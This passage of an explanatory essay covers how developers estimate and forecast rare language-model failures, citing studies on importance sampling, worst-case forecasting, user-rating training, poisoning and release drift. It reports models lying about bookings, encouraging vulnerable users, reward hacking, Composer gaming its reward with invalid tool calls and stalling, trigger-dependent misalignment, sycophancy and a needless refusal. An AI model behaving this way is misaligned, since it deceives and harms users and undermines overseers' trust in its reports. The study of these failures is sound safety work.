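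Suppose the tester makes conversations about blood disorders 10,000 times as common in her test as in real use. Among 10,000 conversations, she will see the disorder about ten times and the bad advice about seven times. To correct for the oversampling, she counts each failure as one ten-thousandth, so her estimate is 7 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10,000, or 7 in 100 million, which is correct. She needs 10,000 conversations instead of 43 million. But the method depends on her choosing blood disorders. If she had filled the test with legal questions instead, the disorder would have been even rarer in the test than in real use.

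Kim and colleagues use a program to choose which values to sample more often. It starts by drawing all the values in a problem equally often, checks which ones appear in the failures, draws those more often in the next round, and repeats. On one template, this cut the number of runs needed for an equally precise estimate by a factor of 156. But if a round produces no failures, the program leaves the sampling unchanged. The team also left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare for them to study. With the blood disorder, a first round of a million conversations would produce no failures 93% of the time.

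Angell and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompts. They compared a model's internal states on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its states as it wrote, which made harmful replies more likely. They then drew replies from this unsafe version and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. On benchmarks for misuse and faults such as flattery and made-up facts, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

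The method is practical for a developer, which has the weights. It still needs a reliable judge of harm and a named kind of harm to steer towards, and it estimates the risk only for a prompt that somebody has already thought of. Even a small change of wording can change the estimate greatly. The team had another model write 25 rewordings of each request, without trying to trick the target. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording.

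A third approach needs neither the weights nor a list of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could be split into four steps of 1 in 10. Their program generates prompts from random numbers, scores each reply for severity, keeps the most severe, and makes small changes to the numbers that produced them. It then raises the severity threshold and repeats. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models write extremely long replies, a fault that wastes computing power.

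This works because a reply of 3,000 words is a step towards one of 10,000, so the program can improve gradually. But a model that gives reckless advice about only one disorder may give good advice about every similar disorder, and then the program has no partial successes to guide it. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts they generate and shouldn't be read as rates in real use.

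### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Forecasting can warn a developer of failures even when testing has produced none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A tester who knows these probabilities can see how close the model came to failing, as well as whether a given reply was good or bad. She can also see how quickly the highest probabilities rise as she tests more prompts.

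The team, mostly researchers at Anthropic, converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). It takes the ten prompts with the highest scores and fits a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast for a deployment of that size. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century.

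In a simplified example with invented numbers, a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth worst has 1 in a million. If she collected one reply per prompt, she would almost certainly see no failures. But the scores for those two prompts are −2.22 and −2.63, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 0.41 to the worst score. If that trend held, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

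To check such forecasts, the team had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of prompts to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error across that wider range was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

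The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. In another experiment, with 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, the team forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

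Most of the misuse results concern one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because the team could calculate its probability with little compute. Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied an even narrower target, a single token, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on whole replies. They estimated the risk of 30% of their reworded requests and used those estimates to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But their simulated deployment consisted of further rewordings of the same 309 requests, which are much easier to forecast than the requests of future users.

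Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over a factor of at most 1,000, always with test prompts and later prompts from the same source. Forecasting from a million test conversations to a day of 100 million is well within that range, but forecasting to a year of such days, or 36.5 billion conversations, is beyond it. Jones and colleagues also point out that real attackers adapt.

The straight line is a weak basis for forecasting the effect of a trigger that nobody has guessed, because it assumes that the worst cases are more extreme versions of the cases in the test. For example, the chance of reckless advice might be below one in a billion in each of a thousand ordinary conversations. A line through the ten worst would not reveal that mentioning a particular disorder raises the chance to 70%. The forecast could help if similar disorders, or a misspelling of the one that triggers the behaviour,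 also made bad advice slightly more likely.

### Searching for a failure

A tester can also look for any input that makes the model fail, instead of estimating how often it fails. Human red teams do this by hand, and programs do it by rewriting prompts and keeping the versions that come closest to making it fail. Eshra and colleagues point out that this shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to ever happen in practice, and can miss real ones by looking at the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

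The chance of finding a triggered behaviour depends almost entirely on which contexts the tester tries. Suppose she lists 1,000 contexts and tries each five times, which takes only 5,000 conversations. She has a 99.76% chance of catching the behaviour if the blood disorder is on her list and no chance if it isn't. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that her list includes it, her overall chance is just under 20%, and doubling the number of trials per context would add almost nothing. She would do better to spend the effort on a longer or better-chosen list.

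This is the clearest case so far in which provenance review could help. If the tester learns from the logs that 4,000 of the ratings in the training data came from one online forum for people with the disorder, she has a reason to add the disorder to her list. Reading the conversations might give her the same idea. Neither would prove that the model has learned anything bad, and most unusual sources will turn out to be harmless, so experiments with real auditors are needed to measure how useful such leads are. But she can follow up a lead with five conversations, so doing so could be worthwhile even if few leads reveal a problem.

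When the cause lies in the reward signals, as with the flattering reply to the business plan, the tester finds no such lead in the logs and has to go back to guessing.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a flight-control program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so one copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years before testers could expect a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

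The two NASA researchers also examined whether a program's record of improvement could replace testing. In one earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive few inputs, and a flight-control system receives ten or more a second.

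Language model developers have an easier task in some ways, because they can run a million conversations at once and nobody expects a chatbot to meet an aviation standard. But for a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a loose limit on yearly failures implies a very low failure rate per conversation.

The simplest Bayesian model starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model of this type as one of its baselines for applying software-reliability methods to language models. If a tester sees n clean conversations, the chance under this model that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After a million clean conversations, the chance that the next million will also be clean is one half, and the chance of a full day without a failure,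 at 100 million conversations, is about 1%. The starting assumption is pessimistic, because a developer usually has reasons to expect a lower failure rate, but those reasons have to come from something other than the test.

In safety-critical work, assurances of very high reliability come partly from how engineers build the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its numerical targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, later called the reliability levels that could be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at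 its strictest level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

In *Design for Validation*, NASA's Johnson and Butler therefore call for mathematical proof that life-critical systems are correct, and for designs simple enough to allow such proof. Others assemble a dependability case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think expert judgement will remain an important part of such cases, because certainty about a safety claim is rarely possible.

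The comparison only partly supports the second position. Engineers can reason from a flight-control program's code to its behaviour, but nobody can yet do that with billions of weights, and a log of who supplied the training data is much weaker evidence than a proof. Model developers can more easily copy the practice of making explicit claims. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For a chat model, that would mean naming the behaviour, the mix of conversations and the rate. A million clean tests can support the claim that "fewer than 3 in a million ordinary conversations contain reckless medical advice". That claim could still be true of a model that gives such advice to most people who ask about one rare disorder.

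## Can training on usage data create behaviours that appear only in some contexts?

A model that gives reckless advice only to people who mention a particular blood disorder could have learned this from poisoned data. It could also have learned something similar from the ratings of well-meaning ordinary users. Users rate replies in particular conversations, and the model can often tell from a conversation what kind of reply the user will like.

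### How 2% of users can change the replies they get

Suppose people write to a chatbot about their gambling. Most of them want to stop and give good ratings to replies that help them do it. Two per cent want permission to carry on, and they rate encouragement highly. These are invented average scores:

| | Reply that urges them to stop | Reply that encourages them |
|---|---|---|
| The 98% who want help | 0.8 | 0.2 |
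| The 2% who want permission | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the model can't tell the groups apart, urging everyone to stop earns 0.792 on average and encouraging everyone earns 0.214, so the majority's ratings keep it from encouraging the minority. If it can tell them apart, it does best by encouraging only the 2% minority, which earns 0.802.

Because the model learns from individual conversations, a gain of 0.01 can matter even though it would look like only a slight improvement in an A/B test. In conversations with the 2%, encouragement scores 0.9 and the frank reply 0.4, and the other 98% never rate replies in those conversations.

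The two groups' ratings can still interfere with each other, because the same weights produce every reply. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Conditional misalignment* that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to features of the prompt. In the gambling example, the majority's ratings would counteract a general shift towards encouragement, but would have much less effect on a tendency tied to signs that only the 2% show.

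Those signs have to be fairly reliable. Encouraging someone from the 2% gains 0.5 and encouraging anyone else loses 0.6. If a share s of the people who show a certain sign belong to the 2%, encouraging everyone who shows it pays when

0.5s > 0.6(1 − s),

which means s must be above 6/11, or about 55%. Even if all of the 2% show the sign, it can appear in at most about 1.7% of the others. "I have a system" might be distinctive enough, but "I'm stressed" surely isn't.

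### The first experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model directly on them, and repeated the cycle with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

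The researchers built four kinds of conversation, in which simulated users talked about personal problems, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something risky or discussed politics. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies in some way. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that and tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted it. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the model lied that it had made the booking, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

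The team then made the personal-problem conversations more realistic by splitting the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish, and the rest preferred sound advice. A short profile, like the memory some chatbots keep about a user, described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could sell medication from work to pay for tickets, and the model called the plan clever.

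The word "gullible" in a profile is an unusually strong clue, so the team tried weaker ones, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red things and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suspect that "gullible" had made it more careful. When the team removed the profiles and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled with one turn to reply but not with two. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

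This makes ratings from users risky in a way that ratings from paid annotators mostly are not. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's own messages reveal something about the person who will rate the reply. Two datasets with the same conversations and ratings could therefore carry different risks, and a reviewer would need to know who gave the ratings.

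### What the standard tests showed

The team gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether the model's feedback on a poem or an argument is more positive when the user claims to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model finishes sentences.

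Even when every user in training was gameable, the scores often didn't change. When only 2% were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. That isn't very surprising, since quiz questions and poems don't look much like a message from a lonely gambler who trusts the chatbot.

Safety training made the tests more misleading. When the team mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, the test scores improved but the harmful behaviour hardly fell. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

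These tests were narrow, and OpenAI's current ones come much closer to the behaviour. Deployment simulation would replay some of the gamblers' conversations, and the simulated users in OpenAI's mental health tests might resemble the 2%. Still, if 1 conversation in 1,000 is about gambling, encouraging 2% of those gamblers affects 2 in 100,000 conversations, which is just below the lowest rate that OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 could rule out. A replay would also have to include the user's profile whenever it contained the clue.

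Williams, Carroll and colleagues recommend checking how a model replies to conversations like those it was trained on, which only the developer can do. This is still a test of outputs, but choosing the conversations requires a record of the training data.

### When the safety training covers only chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. According to Dubiński and colleagues, learning to reward hack also led the models to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

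Anthropic's team then gave the models standard safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misbehaviour disappeared in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

The explanation may be similar to the one in the gambling example. Safety training rewarded good conduct in chats but rarely covered what the models did when they worked with tools. A developer who tested the models only in chats would have released models that still misbehaved in agentic work.

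Both sides can use this result. Anthropic's team found the remaining misbehaviour by testing, with a suite that included agentic scenarios and realistic sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool. But someone who knew that the safety data contained only chats would have had good reason to run those tests first. The study concerns rewards from training tasks, so it shows that training can confine a fault to one kind of situation, but not that users' ratings did so.

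Inoculation prompting worked better. This method adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that exploiting the reward is allowed. It reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

### Faults that appear when a prompt resembles the training data

Dubiński and colleagues then examined whether such remedies remove a fault or only hide it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for harmless dishes without fish. They then looked for misaligned answers, which include dangerous advice and extremist views. The model gave none in response to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. When they asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was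 8.7% when the question came from someone bored on a fishing trip, and zero when it came from someone bored on a road trip.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code that contained security holes. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, under 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. But when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

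In a third experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the general questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The chat training therefore removed most of the misalignment, and what remained was rare even with the trigger.

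The percentages are weak evidence about any product, because nobody would deliberately make poisonous recipes one-fifth of a training set, and because the team used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples, instead of reinforcement learning from ratings. The more useful finding is that the triggers came from the content of the training data. The team thinks a tester who didn't know the data would be unlikely to guess them.

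Knowing the training data doesn't guarantee a good guess at what will trigger a behaviour, though. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. To keep the persona from appearing elsewhere, they used inoculation prompting, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, when questions used the training data's unusual format, that instruction made the model call itself Hitler almost every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought out the persona at a substantial rate. A reviewer with the full record would have tried the first instruction but might not have thought of the second.

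The risk is probably smaller in Anthropic's pipeline, where the model learns from its own outputs and reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on another model's wrong answers and one on its own. When the training instruction was repeated, the first gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time and the second 11.6%. Related instructions produced no misaligned answers from the second. In a similar experiment with a DeepSeek model, adding written reasoning to the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. They didn't test full reinforcement learning.

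### What attackers could do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that malicious ratings can change what a small model claims to be true while barely changing its score on a general knowledge test (from 63.2% to 62.9% when the attacker had direct access to the training data). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed roughly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

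Both results weaken the argument that a company's enormous amount of honest data will outweigh a few bad examples. The gambling example also weakens it, even though it involves no attacker. Honest data protects a model only where it covers the same situations as the bad data.

### How far this applies to real products

Larger models don't seem to be much better protected. Williams, Carroll and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour rise after training on ratings in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model the size of the leading commercial ones. However, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI pick up other habits tied to superficial features of a prompt.

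When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because it mistook the request for fraud. Researchers reworded each of the prompts that had caused the most serious failures 20 times and collected 100 replies to every version. The failures generally recurred in tens of per cent of the replies.

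Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to the way developers assemble training data from separate batches, each with its own style. They could trace failures to the data only in Tülu 3, an open model whose makers published its training set, and they didn't examine whether any came from usage data. Their search method is encouraging for the view that testing makes data review unnecessary, because it found failures in commercial models without access to their training data. The method combines features of prompts, such as subject or format, and concentrates on the combinations that produce the unwanted behaviour, but someone has to describe the kind of behaviour first.

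The use of simulated users is a bigger difference between the 2024 experiments and real products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues concede that parts of their setup were unrealistic, including the booking tool that always failed. They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users rate replies similarly.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, the assistant had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often by agreeing with what the user already believed. For example, it agreed with some users who thought they were the target of a conspiracy. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential favourably, so their ratings would be a risky reward signal.

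The conversations also clustered by subject, which the mechanism depends on. The study found moderate or severe potential for some loss of the user's judgement in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. It measured potential rather than actual harm, and didn't test the effect of training on the ratings.

About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, so the group at risk may be smaller than the 2% in the experiments. With the invented gambling scores, a group of 1 in 300 would be worth targeting only if its identifying sign appeared in under 0.3% of other people's conversations. A real product would probably also have a reward model between the ratings and the new version, and that model would have to learn the sign too. Both facts make accidental targeting less likely, but many real conversations are longer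 than the two turns that the small Llama model needed.

Filtering the data helps only in part. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini inspect each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, this removed most of the bad examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their bookings instead, which the filter often missed. A filter in 2026 could use a far better model, so this part of the result may not hold up, but a more capable model in training may also find subtler ways to earn good ratings.

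There appears to be no published case of a released model that learned from users' ratings to single out vulnerable people. The over-agreeable GPT-4o update shows that real ratings can push a model in the wrong direction, but it is not such a case, because the flattery was general enough for ordinary users to notice quickly. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The lack of a published case isn't strong evidence that the problem doesn't occur, because outsiders can't see the ratings, people who like a harmful reply rarely complain, and an experiment on real users would be hard to justify ethically.

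The closest documented case is Cursor's coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two habits it learned from live use. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

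In both cases, the trigger was a task that Composer was likely to get wrong. The harm was modest, and the account comes from a company describing problems it had already solved. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with such tricks with real users than in simulated training, because people who need working code will object. That is plausible for code, but the gambler who wanted encouragement would not object to receiving it.

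The broken calls are also the best example here of a problem that a provenance review might have caught early. Cursor discarded invalid calls when it selected its data, so a record of the selection would have included that rule. A reviewer could then have asked which failures the rule would hide from the reward signal, before Composer learned to exploit it. The second habit came from the reward formula, which falls under process review.

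## Can an unwanted behaviour grow while each release passes its tests?

Developers usually compare a new version with the one it would replace. Suppose a company lets each release show up to 10% more of an unwanted behaviour than the release before it. If a model flatters the owners of bad business plans in 1% of cases, and every new version uses its whole allowance, the rate after eight releases is

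1% × 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14%.

Every release has passed, but the model now flatters more than twice as often as the original version. If the company had compared each release with the original under the same 10% rule, it would have stopped the second one, which flatters 21% more often.

Comparing with a fixed version also takes far less data to detect slow growth. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester needs about 128,000 conversations from each version. To detect the full rise from 1% to 2.14%, she needs about 1,500. With 1,500 conversations from each version, checking the first release alone would raise an alarm about 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected from two identical models.

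Even with the same test questions, developers can miss an unwanted behaviour that grows gradually if they compare each release only with the previous one. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool for checking updates to text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Its developers ran one stored test set on four versions of a classifier, comparing each version with the previous one, and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The tool had saved every version's outputs, so they could have compared the last version with the first without running more tests.

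*RADE* (2026), a framework for systems that choose whether to answer a request, decline it or pass it to a person, measures drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. It recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Adding up the drift from each update gives an upper limit on the total. If eight updates each change the outcome for 1% of requests, the last version differs from the original on at most 8%, but you can't tell from the sum whether the changes went in the same direction. The measure also misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. If a model used to criticise a bad business plan and now praises it, its drift is zero because it answered both times.

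Real behaviour rarely grows at a steady 10%. ChatGPT's rate of extremist content, for example, rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 was a clear improvement on GPT-5.1 but about eight times worse than GPT-5, although GPT-5's rate is so low that it probably reflects only a case or two.

### A statistical test for changed behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that needs only black-box access. An auditor sends the same prompts to a baseline model and to the current one, and a scoring program gives each reply a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. She then places imaginary bets that the two models' scores differ, starting with a stake of 1. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, sets each bet. Each prompt multiplies the stake by

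(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε,

where b and b′ are the baseline's score and the current model's score, φ is the network's output for a score, and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the auditor is willing to accept.

If the models behave alike, the stake does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who declares a change when it reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long she keeps testing. With most ordinary statistical tests, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look convincing would produce more false alarms.

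The tolerance lowers the return on every bet. Suppose that with no tolerance, the network's bets would raise the stake by 1% per prompt, so that it reached 20 after about 300 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038 it would take about 490 prompts, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the stake would shrink, so the auditor would probably never declare a change.

To try out the test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten damaged copies of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

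They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five copies became more toxic. One of them, trained on tasks such as describing code and spotting stereotypes, ended up further from the original than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. With the tolerance set at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, the test flagged all five. As the researchers raised the tolerance, it flagged fewer, and eventually none.

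The auditor chooses the baseline. In one of the researchers' examples, a regulator compares a deployed model with the version it certified, so the baseline stays fixed. In another, a company keeps fine-tuning its own model and wants to detect drastic changes. Suppose that company sets a tolerance of 0.01, and each release is 0.008 from its predecessor, always in the more toxic direction. Every release passes if the company compares it with the one before, but the second release is already 0.016 from the original, and a test against the original will flag it if the company uses enough prompts. By the eighth release the distance from the original is 0.064, not far below the 0.076 that separated Llama 3 from the version tuned to refuse less.

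To have a fixed reference, a company must keep the old model in working order, or at least save its replies to the test prompts. Saved replies are cheaper, but they can't show how the old model would have answered a question that wasn't in the original tests.

The test works only for behaviour that somebody can score, and Richter and colleagues consider measuring deception an open problem. They also warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. It would miss the reckless advice about one blood disorder, whichever version served as the baseline.

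Outsiders may not know which version they are testing, because a provider can point the same model name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a single version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated the questions. None of the studies in the survey reported the smallest change it could have detected, so if one had found no change, a reader couldn't have told whether the model was stable or the measurement was too coarse.

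### How an over-agreeable GPT-4o passed

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. OpenAI had first tested many of the changes separately, and each of the main ones, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

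*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose a version to release. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

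The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, the company had identified the correct problem before the release but gave more weight to the numbers.

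OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made them part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so no technical obstacle prevented a test.

The company finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users quickly complained. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

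But that previous version, GG, had problems too. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reports that users had already complained after the 27 March update that ChatGPT was too eager to please. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

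A sycophancy test that compared HH with GG would have measured only the latest increase. A company can avoid this by choosing a separate reference version for each behaviour. OpenAI could have judged flattery against a version from before March and mathematics against GG. Nobody has published sycophancy rates for the successive versions of GPT-4o, so it is not known how much of the problem came from each update.

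Even a simple test would probably have caught HH's flattery, which was broad enough for ordinary users to spot over a weekend, but OpenAI would still have had to act on the result. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, criticised the company for not running the right tests but also wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown. OpenAI had already received one warning from its testers, but it released the model because the A/B results were good. It has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B results look good, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

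A reviewer checking where the data came from would probably have found nothing wrong, because the ratings came from real users. A reviewer checking the training process would have had a better chance of finding the problem, but she would have had to examine all the changes together, since each looked beneficial on its own. She would still have needed a test to find out how flattering the resulting model was.

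Testers and users noticed the behaviour, and a review of the training found the likely cause. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account, various teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI is more cautious and mentions memory as another possible contributor. The clearest check would be to retrain the model without the new signal and compare the two, but OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

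### The goblins

Unlike flattery, some unwanted behaviours are not known risks. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

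The word became 2.75 times as common in one release, so a rule that allowed a 10% rise per release would have flagged it. But nobody had a reason to count it before the release, and when OpenAI did, the numbers didn't seem especially alarming. The metaphors were harmless, and the company moved on.

The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and one of them, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

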